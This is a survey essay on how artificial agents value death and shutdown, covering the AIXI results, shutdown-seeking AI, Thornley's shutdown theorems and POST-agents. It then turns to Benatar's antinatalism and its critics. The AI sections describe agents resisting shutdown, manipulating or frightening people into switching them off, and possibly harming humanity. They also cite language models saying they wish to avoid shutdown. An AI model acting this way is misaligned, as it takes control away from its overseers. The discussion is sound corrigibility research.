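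A more familiar way to model death is to add a state that the agent can never leave and in which it receives the same reward at every step. Martin and colleagues prove (Theorem 5) that the two models give every policy the same value if the reward in the death state is 0. Suppose the two percepts bring rewards of 1 and 0.5. With the 0.2 probability missing, the expected reward for the next step is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65. A death state adds 0.2 × 0, so the total is still 0.65. Dividing by the 0.8 chance of survival would instead give about 0.81, the average over survival that we rejected earlier.

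AIXI therefore acts as if death had a value of exactly 0, although its definition doesn't state this value. Martin and colleagues work out the consequences for a simpler agent, AIμ, which already knows the true probabilities in its environment. They assume that at least one available action has a value other than 0, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to decide.

If rewards are never negative, AIμ will not take an action that leads to certain, immediate death (Theorem 7), because that action is worth 0 and some other action must be worth more. If all rewards are negative, AIμ will choose certain death whenever it can (Theorem 8), because every action that lets it continue is worth less than 0. Changing the reward range from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best, even though the two scales are interchangeable in many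 other settings.

A designer can prevent this by adding an explicit death state and shifting its reward along with all the others. The theorems also cover only actions that are certain to end the run. An exercise in the textbook chapter considers an unreliable exit. An agent receives a reward of −1 for each step in one room and −2 for each step in another, and an attempt to leave either room works one time in ten. If the agent keeps trying to leave, its expected total reward is −10 from the first room and −20 from the second. An agent in the second room can also try to move to the first, which works four times in five. Doing this before trying to leave raises its expected total to −12.5, so it should put off trying to leave even though every step has a negative reward.

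### Growing confidence in survival

AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, and it can only learn while alive. Suppose an agent starts with two equally likely hypotheses, one in which each step has a 10% chance of killing it and one in which every step is safe. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous hypothesis by 0.9. After surviving 20 steps, the agent gives that hypothesis a probability of about 11%, and after 50, about 0.5%.

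Only the agent's death could be evidence for the dangerous hypothesis, and a dead agent can't update its beliefs. Martin and colleagues prove this in general for AIXI. The probability AIXI assigns to the true, risky environment never rises relative to the probability it assigns to a safe but otherwise identical one (Theorem 10). As a run continues, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step approaches 0, whatever the real chance is (Theorem 11).

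AIXI doesn't know the probability of the danger in advance, so its survival is real evidence about it. Papineau warned against the mistake of drawing this inference when the probability is already known, as it is for AIμ, whose estimate doesn't change.

The result is also compatible with AIXI believing that some actions would kill it. Martin and colleagues write that AIXI learns "that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". Suppose one action is always safe and another is always fatal. An agent that only takes the safe action learns nothing about the other, because it would observe the same things whether or not the other action was fatal. It can therefore stay convinced that the other action would kill it.

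No one could build AIXI or AIμ exactly as defined, because no computer could carry out the calculations. Martin and colleagues warn that agents people can build may behave differently. A real agent also might not pursue reward at all, because training with rewards may give it some other goal that happened to earn high rewards during training. The theorems still show that two agents can reason equally well and differ over survival only because their designers set the zero point of the reward scale differently.

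### An agent that wants only to stop

Martin and colleagues suggest that giving an agent negative rewards could have a practical use, because an agent that became capable enough to be dangerous would also be capable enough to end its own run, and would do so. They add that such an agent would itself be a safety risk.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) develops this idea into a proposal to build AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down, and to place obstacles between the AI and that goal. People would remove the obstacles in exchange for useful work. For example, a company worried about hacking could lock the shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. Until the AI learned to hack, its best way to reach the button would be to complete its assigned tasks. If it did learn, it would open the safe and switch itself off.

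Goldstein and Robinson think the goal of shutting down has some advantages over more ordinary goals. It is much easier to define than human flourishing, and designers could train for it by rewarding an AI whenever it pressed a shutdown button. It would also give the AI less reason to keep acquiring resources. An AI told to make a thousand paperclips might never be certain that it had made enough, and might keep counting them or making spares. An AI that has shut down can do nothing further. While it is still running, it can't falsely believe that it has succeeded, because a thinking agent can be certain that it exists.

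Training could still go wrong. An AI might come to value pressing the button rather than shutting down, and stop the button from shutting it down so that it could keep pressing it. Or it might try to shut down as many times as possible, which would require someone to keep restarting it.

The main objection comes from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, who argued that an AI with this goal would manipulate people into shutting it down. It could do so by being useless or unpleasant, or by frightening them. Goldstein and Robinson discuss more serious dangers. The AI might kill many people along with itself if that were the most reliable way to shut down. If it regarded all its copies as parts of itself, it might try to destroy the world to make sure none survived. It might also try to disempower humanity before attempting to shut down, in case the attempt failed and it got no second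 chance.

They answer the last worry by arguing that attacking humanity would be a less reliable route to shutdown than simply trying to shut down, since people might fight back. People who noticed such an attack could also just shut the AI down. They treat manipulation in general as a problem of designing the obstacles to shutdown well. Suppose an AI that is supposed to draw cute animals starts producing disturbing pictures so that its users will turn it off. The users do so, and the designers change the next version so that drawing the animals is the better route to shutdown. One possibility is to respond to bad behaviour with a slow shutdown, which leaves the AI with too little computing power to do anything more but does not turn it off completely.

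This reply works well for disturbing pictures, because the designers get to try again. It is weaker for an AI that could do something irreversible. If people will always shut down an AI that makes a serious enough threat, an AI that can predict this will see that making one is an effective way to reach its goal. Goldstein and Robinson accept that it may be impossible to design good enough obstacles for a superintelligent agent, though they think this would be hard to prove. They also suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs only to test a development process, and giving deployed AIs some other goal. That would avoid the manipulation of users, but the deployed AIs would no longer shut themselves down if they became dangerous.

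### Why indifference is so fragile

If an agent that wants to stop is dangerous and one that wants to continue may resist being switched off, the natural solution is an agent that doesn't care whether it is switched off. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about why this is hard to achieve. He asks when an agent with a shutdown button would leave the button alone while otherwise pursuing its goals competently.

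The First Theorem implies that, under some mild conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent that prefers the opposite will try to get it pressed. One condition is that the agent does not object to interfering with the button as such. Another assumption is that the agent gives up nothing by interfering.

The Second Theorem shows that an agent with complete and transitive preferences will rarely lack a preference between a short run and a long one. Thornley gives the example of an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in a run, which can be short or long. For a run of either length, it prefers to find more facts. Suppose it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two. It must then prefer a short run with four facts to that long run, and a long run with three facts to that short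 run. Each short run can therefore be exactly as good as at most one long run, so the agent can be indifferent about at most six of the 36 possible pairs.

The Third Theorem suggests that a patient agent, one that will give up something now for a larger gain later, will often interfere with the button even when this means giving up something it values. Suppose the fact-finding agent doesn't care whether an idle step comes before shutdown. Then finding 50 facts and shutting down is as good for it as finding 50 facts, finding none in the next step, and then shutting down. But if it is patient, it should prefer to find no facts in the first step and 101 in the second. By transitivity, it also prefers this to finding 50 facts and shutting down straight away, so it would give up 50 facts now to keep running for another step.

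The agent in this example was initially indifferent about the extra step but still had a reason to resist. By the same reasoning, there are other cases in which an indifferent agent would give something up to bring shutdown forward. In his later work Thornley calls indifference a "knife edge", because any improvement to either run makes the agent prefer that run. More patient agents are generally more useful, but they will also give up more to control the button.

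Designers could instead train the agent to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley doubts that anyone could be sure this had worked. An agent can interfere by blocking the button, hiding its behaviour, making promises or building a decoy. Training against each method in turn might produce separate aversions, none of which covers a method the designers had not thought of. Even a general aversion might be too weak to stop the agent when it had a lot to gain.

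### Dropping some preferences between lives of different length

The Second and Third Theorems both assume completeness, the axiom that an agent can rank any two options. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes giving it up. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is roughly a whole possible life of the agent. Such an agent prefers some ten-step lives to others, but has no preference between any ten-step life and any eleven-step life, however good or bad either is.

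Thornley uses "preference" to mean only a pattern of behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose the first, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose each. As with the careers in music and law, a small improvement to one option need not create a preference for it. Someone might pick at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still do so if the mint came with chocolate chips.

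A competent agent is never certain how long it will run, so whatever it does, it has some chance of a short life and some chance of a long one. Thornley argues that if the agent picks at random between lives of different length, it will not give anything up to change these chances, just as someone happy with any flavour would not bribe the shopkeeper to make one more likely. His argument implies that the agent would not make sacrifices to resist shutdown, even though its random choices might suggest that it would resist half the time.

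He then derives a rule for choosing between options that leave the same lengths possible. The agent should choose $X$ over $Y$ if

$$\sum_{l} u_l(X_l) > \sum_{l} u_l(Y_l)$$

where $u_l(X_l)$ is the expected utility of $X$ if the agent's life turns out to have length $l$. The probabilities of the different lengths do not appear in the formula. The agent behaves as if it were certain that it could not affect when it will be shut down.

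The table applies this rule to an agent that cares only about paperclips. The paperclip numbers and probabilities are Thornley's. In the last column, a paperclip counts the same however long the run lasts.

| Option | Paperclips in a short life | Paperclips in a long life | Chance of a long life | Expected paperclips | Sum that ignores the chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 4 |
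| Resist | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Resist, if success is a sign of power | 0 | 10 | 0.9 | 9 | 10 |
| Resist cheaply, if success is a sign of power | 0 | 11 | 0.1001 | 1.1 | 11 |

In the first two rows, an ordinary expected-utility maximiser would resist shutdown, because resisting makes a long life likely and a long life is more productive. A POST-agent would allow shutdown, because it would make one fewer paperclip by resisting, however long it lives, and it places no value on making a long life more likely.

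This looks like a well-known mistake. Suppose a shady character offers to protect your parked car for $10. Whether you come back to an intact windscreen or a smashed one, you would rather not have paid. It doesn't follow that you should refuse, because paying makes a smashed windscreen much less likely. Thornley answers that the comparison fails because you prefer paying and having an intact windscreen to not paying and having a smashed one, whereas the POST-agent has no such preference for a long life over a short one. The agent is consistent, but the same indifference would give it no reason to protect itself from accidents, if an accident counts as being shut down.

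The argument is weaker in the last two rows of the table. If the agent thinks that resisting and surviving would be a sign that it was powerful enough to make many more paperclips, the rule favours resisting. Thornley replies that surviving after an attempt that used very few resources would be an even stronger sign of power, so the agent would choose that kind of attempt. In his example, this raises the chance of a long life only from 0.1 to 0.1001. The reply works only if such attempts usually fail, which may not be true if the people in charge are careless. An agent could also prevent shutdown by accident, for instance by building a factory on top of the only shutdown button, so Thornley recommends having several ways to switch it off.

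An agent with incomplete preferences can also be led through a series of trades that leaves it paying for something it could have had for free. It can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers think this is irrational, because the agent's choices then depend on what has already happened. That hardly matters for Thornley's purposes, since he is asking what kind of agent people could build and safely switch off. To train one, he suggests lowering the reward each time the agent chooses the same run length again, while preventing it from observing or remembering its earlier choices. He and his coauthors report that this works well with simple reinforcement-learning agents.

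### What language models say about shutdown

Thornley's definition of preference makes it harder to learn what an AI prefers by asking it. His 2024 paper cites studies from 2022 and 2023 in which language models sometimes said they wanted to avoid shutdown because it would keep them from achieving their goals. The models had learned from human writing, including stories about robots that fear being switched off, so they could give such answers without any stable ranking of outcomes. Researchers would learn more by offering a model the same choice many times, varying the wording and the size of the sacrifice, and checking whether it consistently gave something up to keep running or to stop.

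## Could existing be worse than never existing for everyone?

The agents discussed so far already exist and choose whether to go on existing. The South African philosopher David Benatar considers other people's earlier choice about whether to start a life. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he argues that coming into existence always harms the person, even if they enjoy their life, and that having children is therefore wrong. Whether this gives anyone a reason to stop existing is a separate question, since a person who is already alive has something to lose.

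Benatar has two main arguments. One compares pleasure and pain with their absence, and it applies to every life that contains anything bad. The other is that human lives are much worse than most people think.

### Four claims about pleasure and pain

In 2012 Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm*, restated the first argument while replying to a group of critics. It has four premises:

1. It is bad when pain is present.
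2. It is good when pleasure is present.
3. It is good when pain is absent, even if nobody is there to enjoy its absence.
4. It is not bad when pleasure is absent, unless somebody is deprived of it.

"Pain" and "pleasure" stand for everything that makes a life go badly or well.

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present: bad | Absent: good |
| Pleasure | Present: good | Absent: not bad |

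Benatar compares the two cells in each row. Never existing has an advantage in the first row. In the second, he thinks existing has no advantage, because there is nobody to miss the pleasure. He concludes that never existing is better overall, since it is better in one way and worse in none. A life with nothing bad in it would be an exception, but nobody has such a life.

Benatar calls the absence of pain good because it is better than the pain the person would have had, and he calls the absence of pleasure "not bad" because he thinks it is no worse than the pleasure would have been. He does not think either absence has value in itself when nobody exists. John Broome objects to such comparisons because, if a person had never lived, there would have been nobody for that to be worse for. Benatar replies that we can judge both outcomes by the interests of the person who exists in one of them.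 Piller (2022), in *Benatar's Anti-Natalism*, similarly argues that a living person can truly say that living is better for them than never having lived, although nothing would have been better or worse for them if they had never lived.

### The judgements behind the asymmetry

Claims 3 and 4 treat pain and pleasure differently, and Benatar's main reason for accepting this asymmetry is that it explains four common judgements:

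- We have a duty not to create people who would be miserable, but no duty to create people who would be happy.
- It is strange to have a child for the sake of the benefits that child will enjoy, but not strange to avoid having a child because it would suffer.
- Parents can regret, for a child's sake, having created a child who suffers. Nobody can regret, for a child's sake, having failed to create a happy one.
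- We are sad about people suffering in distant places, but not about the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island.

Other philosophers explain these judgements without the asymmetry. Elizabeth Harman suggests that we have strong reasons to avoid causing suffering and much weaker reasons to cause good experiences. Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, finds this incomplete, because we have a much stronger reason to save someone's life, and so give them decades of happiness, than to create a new person who would have as many happy decades. Both acts cause good experiences, so Harman's distinction doesn't explain the difference.

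David Boonin accepts that never existing can be worse for a possible person who would have been happy. But he thinks making things worse for someone is wrong only if that person is actual, and a couple who decide not to have a child make things worse for no actual person. Benatar replies that this explains the judgement about duties but not the other three, which are about what is good or regrettable. If the absence of happy people is worse for them, there is something to regret about the empty island.

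This reply is fair if one principle has to explain all four judgements. But the judgement about the island is weaker evidence than the one about duties. People may feel no sadness about absent strangers simply because there is nobody in particular to think about. Skott Brill suggests that perhaps we should regret their absence.

### Can the four cells have numbers?

Suppose someone's life would contain 1,000 units of pleasure and a single pinprick, which counts as −1. *Sick and Healthy* (Brill, 2012) uses the pinprick to illustrate how little pain it takes for the asymmetry to make existence a net harm.

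If we give both absences 0, existing scores 999 and never existing scores 0, so existing is far better. Benatar rejects this scoring because giving absent pleasure 0 would make the 1,000 units of pleasure an advantage of existing, which would contradict claim 4. To remove the advantage, we have to give absent pleasure at least 1,000. If we give it exactly 1,000, never existing scores 1,000 and existing scores 999 because of the pinprick.

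Suppose the same person might instead have had a life with only 500 units of pleasure. To cancel that pleasure, its absence has to score 500. But never existing is the same outcome whichever life we compare it with, so a utility function can give it only one number. The agent that averaged over the futures in which it survived had a similar problem, because the value it implicitly gave to death changed with the gamble.

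Brown (2011) argues in *Better Never to Have Been Believed* that Benatar's theory has a defect already known from similar theories. In his example, Jemima never exists in one possible world, exists without feeling pleasure or pain in a second, and feels only pleasure in a third. Brown understood Benatar to mean that the third world is better for Jemima than the second, although both are exactly as good for her as the first. Benatar answered that he ranks the first world above the second.

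In *Reply to Benatar*, Brown (2013) accepted this correction and changed the example. In the new version, Jemima has some pleasure in the second world and more in the third, with no pain in either. Benatar had written that if a life contains only good, "we should be indifferent between such an existence and never existing". By that reasoning, both lives must be just as good as never existing, although one is better than the other.

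Benatar could try saying that never existing is incomparable with the two lives instead of equal to them. As with the careers in music and law, improving one option slightly need not settle how it ranks against the other, so there need be no contradiction. But the pinprick brings the contradiction back:

1. Never existing is better for Jemima than 1,000 units of pleasure with a pinprick, by Benatar's argument.
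2. A life with 1,000 units and a pinprick is better for her than a life with 500 units and no pain.
3. So never existing is better for her than 500 units and no pain.

The conclusion contradicts Benatar's remark about lives that contain only good. He could reply that the life with 500 units does contain something bad, because Jemima exists and lacks the other 500. But then even a painless life would be a harm unless it contained as much pleasure as possible. He could also deny that "better than" is transitive, but then no utility function could represent his ranking.

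### Does the argument misuse "better"?

Bradley (2010), in *Benatar and the Logic of Betterness*, argues more generally that if pleasure is good and its absence is not, pleasure must be better than its absence, whatever numbers we assign them.

Philosophers have defined "good" in terms of "better" in two ways. On one definition, something is good if it is better than its absence. Claim 2 then implies that pleasure is better than no pleasure. On the other definition, something is good if it is better than something neutral, and two things have the same value if neither is better than the other. Benatar holds that pleasure is not better than its absence in someone who never exists, and the absence is presumably not better than the pleasure either, so the two have the same value. Since the absence is not good, the pleasure is not good either, which contradicts claim 2.

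According to Draper, Benatar answers the argument from the first definition by specifying that pleasure is better than an absence that deprives somebody, which he has never denied. He also says that calling pleasure good in itself could mean either that it is good for existing beings to have pleasure or that it is good for there to be beings that have it. He accepts only the first. To show why, he invents "shmersons", who would greatly enjoy putting their fingers in their ears if they existed. It seems bizarre to think that the world is worse because there are none.

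The example makes the second meaning less attractive, but it doesn't establish the whole asymmetry. Suppose shmersons would find it agonising to have ears. If their missing pleasure doesn't matter because they don't exist, it isn't obvious why their missing agony should make things better. Bradley makes the same point about one possible reply for Benatar. If absent pleasure has no value, not even zero, because it is not a state of any person, then absent pain has no value either. The objection to claim 4 then fails, but so does claim 3.

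Benatar also offers an analogy about two people. Sick often falls ill but recovers quickly, while Healthy never falls ill and lacks the ability to recover quickly. The ability is good for Sick, but Healthy is no worse off without it. Brill objects that this ability has only instrumental value, so it is worth nothing to someone who never needs it, whereas pleasure has final value. Benatar replies that he needed an example of an absent good that deprives nobody, and that for a person who exists, only an instrumental good could be such an example. This explains his choice, but someone who thinks that final goods work differently has no reason to accept the comparison.

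Bradley considers whether Benatar could call pleasure and its absence incomparable. He asks why pain would be comparable with its absence when pleasure is not, and he argues that a chain of comparisons would link pleasure to its absence anyway. The second point is weak. Careers in music and law are both better than a lifetime of torture, but that doesn't mean they can be ranked against each other.

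Draper develops the idea of incomparability and accepts all four of Benatar's claims. She thinks a person's pain is bad whether or not they exist, but their pleasure has value only if they exist at some time. The standards for judging a happy life therefore depend on whether the person ever exists. If Jane exists, her pleasure counts, and her life is better than never existing. If she never exists, her pleasure has no value but her pain would still have been bad, so never existing is better. Draper sees no reason to favour either set of standards, and concludes that neither outcome is better and that they are not equal. To avoid this conclusion, Benatar would have to count only the standards that apply in both outcomes. Draper rejects this because it implies that a very good life is worse than none.

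Piller also accepts the four claims when read as comparisons, but argues that the conclusion depends on an ambiguity between them. Claim 3 makes sense from the standpoint of someone who exists and would be better off without their pain, while claim 4 relies on the fact that nothing is better or worse for someone who never exists. Combining the two claims changes the standpoint partway through the comparison.

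*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) uses principles about risk to argue against the view that a world with an added person is incomparable to the same world without them.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | Both exist, with slightly better lives | Neither exists |
| Second gamble | Only the first child exists | Only the second child exists |

Under both gambles, each child has an even chance of existing. The lives in the first gamble are slightly better, so that gamble seems better for each child and therefore better overall. But if outcomes with different numbers of people can't be compared, no possible outcome of the first gamble is better than any possible outcome of the second, and it is hard to see how the first gamble could then be better. Draper can reply that she is comparing only what is good for Jane, and that one world might still be better than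 another for other reasons.

### Parts of a life and whole lives

Even if we accept the asymmetry, we still have to decide what to apply it to. Yoshizawa (2021), in *A Dilemma for Benatar's Asymmetry Argument*, points out that the four everyday judgements are about whole lives, such as those of happy or miserable people, whereas Benatar applies the asymmetry to particular pleasures and pains. He has to get from the parts of a life to the whole, and he can do so in either of two orders.

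We can see the difference by comparing the happy life, which has 1,000 units of pleasure and a pinprick, with a miserable life that has 1 unit of pleasure and 1,000 units of pain. The numbers make the steps easier to follow, but Yoshizawa's argument doesn't need an exact way of adding up the pleasure and pain in a life.

| Order of evaluation | Happy life | Miserable life |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each pleasure and pain with its absence, then judge the life | Only the pinprick counts: a harm of 1 | Only the pain counts: a harm of 1,000 |
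| Judge the life, then compare it with its absence | Good, but its absence is not bad | Bad, and its absence is good |

The first order gives Benatar's conclusion that every life is a harm. But it also implies a duty not to create happy people, whereas most people think we have no duty either way. And it implies that we should be relieved when a happy child is not born, and perhaps pleased that the island is uninhabited. The asymmetry was meant to explain everyday judgements, and these are not judgements most people make.

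The second order fits the everyday judgements well. A miserable life is bad and its absence is good, so there is a reason not to create it. A happy life is good but its absence is not bad, so there is no duty to create it and nothing to regret if nobody does. But under this order a happy life is no longer a harm, so the argument against having children fails. Benatar therefore cannot keep both his conclusion and the support of the everyday judgements.

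Benatar might reply that people think imprecisely about having children, and that a good explanation of their judgements can lead to conclusions they did not expect. Yoshizawa answers that this is no reason to prefer Benatar's order when the other order explains the judgements at least as well. Tim Bayne made a similar proposal, that avoiding a miserable life is good but missing out on a happy one is not bad. Benatar objected that Bayne was only restating what needed explaining. This objection does not work against Yoshizawa, who uses Benatar's four claims and changes only their order.

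The dilemma depends on how we describe the everyday judgements. A duty *not* to create happy people is compatible with having no duty to create them, so Benatar's order is consistent with the first judgement as he words it. But common sense also holds that the happiness a child would enjoy is no reason to avoid having the child. Benatar can leave this out of the evidence only if he has an independent reason to think it is mistaken.

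### How good are people's lives?

The asymmetry does not show how large the harm of existence is. In the pinprick case the harm is tiny, and other people's interests could easily outweigh it. Benatar offers his quality-of-life argument both as evidence that the harm is serious and as an independent reason to think that existence is a harm.

The argument begins with three psychological tendencies that, he says, make people's ratings of their own lives unreliable:

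- People tend to be optimistic. They recall good experiences more readily than bad ones and expect the future to go better than it does.
- People adapt. After a misfortune their ratings drop and then return close to the earlier level, even if their lives have not improved.
- People compare themselves with others, so a harm that affects everybody has little effect on the ratings.

Benatar then describes how much suffering the ratings leave out, citing a report that more than 116 million Americans have pain lasting from weeks to years. According to an article in The Philosophers' Magazine, chronic pain is common but chronic pleasure does not exist, and the worst pains are worse than the best pleasures are good. Finally, Benatar argues that parents expose a child to the risk of terrible harm without its consent, which would be troubling even if most lives went well.

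Brooke Trisel, one of the critics Benatar answers, quotes a World Health Organization study in which 22% of primary care patients had persistent pain in the previous year, and points out that 78% did not. Benatar replies that the chance of having such pain at some point in a lifetime is much higher. He is right, but that chance doesn't show how much of a life the pain takes up. The contrast between chronic pain and short-lived pleasure is also less clear than it looks. Intense pleasures are short, but contentment and affection can last for years.

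Most people say in surveys that they are happy, which seems to count against Benatar. He is aware of this research and cites *Most People are Happy*, a paper by the psychologists Ed and Carol Diener. According to Metz in *Contemporary Anti-Natalism, Featuring Benatar's Better Never to Have Been*, the philosopher Saul Smilansky thinks reports of happiness deserve as much trust as reports of pain. Smilansky adds that happiness tends to be higher where we would expect, such as in prosperous and stable countries, which suggests that the answers reflect how people's lives are going.

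Benatar replies that people everywhere could overrate their lives. Suppose the true quality of life is 3 out of 10 in one country and 5 in another, and people in both add 3 points. They will report 6 and 8, so people in the better-off country will still report being happier. The pattern Smilansky describes is therefore compatible with everyone overrating their lives.

The reply is correct, but the evidence of bias has the same limitation. Adding the same number to every rating preserves their order, so we can't tell from the order where a life stops being good. Suppose 5 is neutral and someone rates their life 7. If optimism adds 1 point, the true figure is 6 and the life is good, but if it adds 3, the true figure is 4 and the life is bad. Benatar needs the bias to be large as well as common, and studies showing that people remember pleasant events more often do not establish that it is large.

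Adaptation is especially hard to interpret. Many people in the Swedish survey said they were happy despite being in health states that the public judged worse than being dead. They may have lowered their standards, or their lives may have improved after the illness began. Showing that ratings recover without any improvement in well-being requires a measure of well-being that does not depend on those ratings.

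*Introduction* (Hallich and Hauskeller, 2022) describes two responses that reject Benatar's approach altogether. Michael Hauskeller denies any difference between a life feeling worth living to the person living it and its being worth living. Christine Overall holds that people are the authorities on their own lives. Hauskeller's position seems too strong. It implies that someone with depression who feels that their life is worthless cannot be wrong, and we have good reason to think that such people often are. Evidence that people in general are too optimistic does not show that someone in despair sees their life accurately.

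### Could the appeal to bias be refuted?

Researchers can test part of Benatar's claim that people overestimate the quality of their lives. They can compare people's expectations with what happens to them, and their memories with records made at the time. Benatar also accepts that nobody can be mistaken about whether they are feeling pleasure or pain now. If people reported their feelings at random moments and most of those moments were pleasant, neither poor memory nor optimism about the future could explain the result. This would be evidence against Benatar if well-being consists of pleasure and pain, though he thinks lives are bad on other theories of well-being too.

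Another test would be to study people who lack the biases. Trisel mentions studies in which Japanese participants did not show the usual optimism about the future. Benatar replies that they might still have the other tendencies, and that a group without any of them might rate its lives unfavourably. The second point is a prediction that could be false. If unbiased people still rated their lives well, he would have to give up this part of the argument or propose another bias to explain their answers. Each bias he added without independent evidence would give us less reason to believe him.

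Benatar thinks we should judge lives against perfection, and no survey could refute this claim about the proper standard. Human beings live for less than a century, understand little and often suffer, so their lives fall far short of what we can imagine. Trisel argues that the standard should be what the laws of nature allow, because any choice among impossible standards is arbitrary. Benatar answers that perfection is the highest possible standard, so choosing it is not arbitrary.

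How far a life falls short of perfection does not determine whether it is good enough to start. Benatar compares his standard with an exam marked out of 100, in which the pass mark and the mark for a first-class result are different. This comparison weakens his argument, because a score of 60 is far from 100 but may still be a pass, depending on where the pass mark is set. If only a perfect life is worth starting, then no human life is, but this follows from the choice of threshold and not from any discovery about how people live.

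Benatar's argument about risk is better, because it depends less on how good the average life is. Some children will suffer terribly, and parents cannot be certain that theirs won't. Benatar notes that adults usually choose risks for themselves, whereas parents choose for the child. But it doesn't follow that every such risk is wrong. Parents often take risks on behalf of existing children, though the comparison holds only if the benefits to a future child may count in favour of creating it.

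### Views on which no life scores above zero

Two other views imply that no life can be better than never existing. *Negative utilitarianism*, as Metz defines it, is the view that our only basic duty is to minimise pain, and that pleasure has no moral weight. *Antifrustrationism*, which Fehige (1998) defends in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, is the view that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference.

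If a drug gave you a strong wish for a lamp in an empty room to be on, and someone then switched it on, you would have one more satisfied desire, but it is hard to believe that you would be better off than if you had never taken the drug. The case for antifrustrationism is less convincing for desires that people are glad to acquire, such as an interest in music or a wish to spend time with a new friend. A defender can say that music and friendship satisfy desires the person already had, for example for beauty or company.

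The table below shows how the pinprick life scores on both views, assuming that the person's only frustrated desire is to avoid the pinprick and that this desire has a strength of 1.

| Life | Pleasure minus pain | Negative utilitarianism | Antifrustrationism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy, with a pinprick | 999 | −1 | −1 |
| Long and happy, without a pinprick | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| One moment, containing only the pinprick | −1 | −1 | −1 |
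| Never existing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Antifrustrationism and negative utilitarianism give the same scores here but can differ elsewhere. If a novelist feels no pain but never finishes her book, her frustrated desire counts against her life under antifrustrationism but not under negative utilitarianism.

Both views avoid Brown's objection because they give every outcome a single number. They can do this because they imply that no painless life is better than another. As a result, they also rank the long happy life with a pinprick no higher than a moment that contains only the pinprick. Most people would find it very hard to believe that decades of friendship and enjoyment make no difference to how good a life is. Benatar's asymmetry doesn't imply this, because it lets pleasure count when we compare two lives that somebody lives.

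Defenders can reply that the example leaves out most of what happiness does. The Center for Reducing Suffering describes "minimalist" views on which things make life better by keeping sources of ill-being away. Friendship ordinarily prevents loneliness and enjoyable work prevents boredom, so both would make life better on these views. The organisation also asks whether enough happy moments elsewhere could always make up for agony. Agony is a better reason than a pinprick to doubt that pleasure and pain simply cancel out. But a person can think that nothing makes up for extreme agony and that a happy life easily makes up for a pinprick.

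### Smart's objection

In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart published an influential objection to negative utilitarianism, the view that our only duty is to minimise suffering. He described a ruler who could end all human life instantly and painlessly. Doing so would prevent all future human suffering, so the theory implies that the ruler would have a duty to kill everyone. Smart took this to show that the theory is wrong. Metz says that most contemporary antinatalists avoid relying on negative utilitarianism because of implications like this one.

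One reply is that no such ruler exists. Any real attempt to end human life would cause enormous suffering and would probably fail, so a negative utilitarian has strong reasons to oppose it. This matters a great deal in practice, but it doesn't answer the objection, because Smart asked what would be right if the act were painless and certain to work. In that case, the theory still wrongly implies that the ruler should do it.

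A second reply separates the value of outcomes from what people may do to one another. Someone could hold that an empty world would contain nothing bad and also that people have a right not to be killed. This avoids Smart's conclusion, but only by accepting a duty other than minimising pain, so the theory is no longer negative utilitarianism as Metz defines it. Hallich and Hauskeller report that Benatar, by contrast, would welcome a gradual and painless extinction caused by people ceasing to have children, which would not require killing anybody.

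An antifrustrationist can add that killing everyone would frustrate billions of desires, including people's desires to go on living and to see their children grow up. This gives the ruler a strong reason not to act. But if humanity continues, some of later generations' desires will be frustrated too, and over a long enough future these could outnumber the desires the ruler would frustrate. Since satisfied desires never count in favour of continuing, the reply works only if the future is short or frustration becomes rare.

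Some defenders of negative utilitarianism point out that ordinary utilitarianism has a similar problem. If a ruler could painlessly replace everyone with happier beings, a theory that only adds up happiness and suffering would recommend it. This suggests that part of what is wrong in Smart's case is treating people as replaceable containers for good and bad experiences, which ordinary utilitarians also do. But this reply does not answer the rest of the objection, because an ordinary utilitarian would count the loss of everyone's future happiness as a reason against ending the world.

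The last reply is to count happiness, but for less than suffering. If a unit of suffering counts ten times as much as a unit of pleasure, the pinprick life scores 1,000 − 10 = 990. On this version, the ruler should end the world only if future suffering would exceed a tenth of future happiness. Smart's objection still applies in that case, but the view no longer implies that every life with a pinprick is worse than none.

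## If it is better never to have existed, is it better to stop existing?

Smart's ruler decides for everyone, but we can also ask whether it would be better for one person to stop existing if coming into existence harmed them. *Pro-mortalism* is the view that ceasing to exist is better than continuing to exist for most or all people. Benatar and most other antinatalists reject it, but his critics argue that his premises lead to it. Their dispute is a good test of whether an agent that places a low value on its existence must, to be consistent, prefer to end it.

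### Lives worth starting and lives worth continuing

The phrase "a life worth living" can mean a life worth starting or a life worth continuing, and Benatar thinks we should judge the two by different standards. He suggests that being born without a limb might make a life not worth starting but would not make it worth ending. Christopher Belshaw, also an antinatalist, finds it hard to believe that a missing limb could make a life not worth starting. Benatar answers that the distinction doesn't depend on the example, because some other condition could fall between the two standards.

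Benatar uses different standards for whether a life is worth starting and whether it is worth continuing because, he argues, a merely possible person has no interest in coming into existence, whereas people who exist usually have a strong interest in going on. A life stops being worth continuing only when it is bad enough to defeat that interest. Unlike never existing, death also deprives people of the good things in their future and, Benatar later added, annihilates them.

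Klampfer (2024), in *Miserable, Meaningless Lives and Unwelcome Deaths*, compares continuing a life that was not worth starting to watching a bad film. You might wish you had never started it, but by the middle you want to know how it ends. Klampfer accepts that such a life could be worth continuing, but he denies that wanting to see the ending is enough to make it worthwhile. Whether you should stay depends on whether the rest of the film is good for you.

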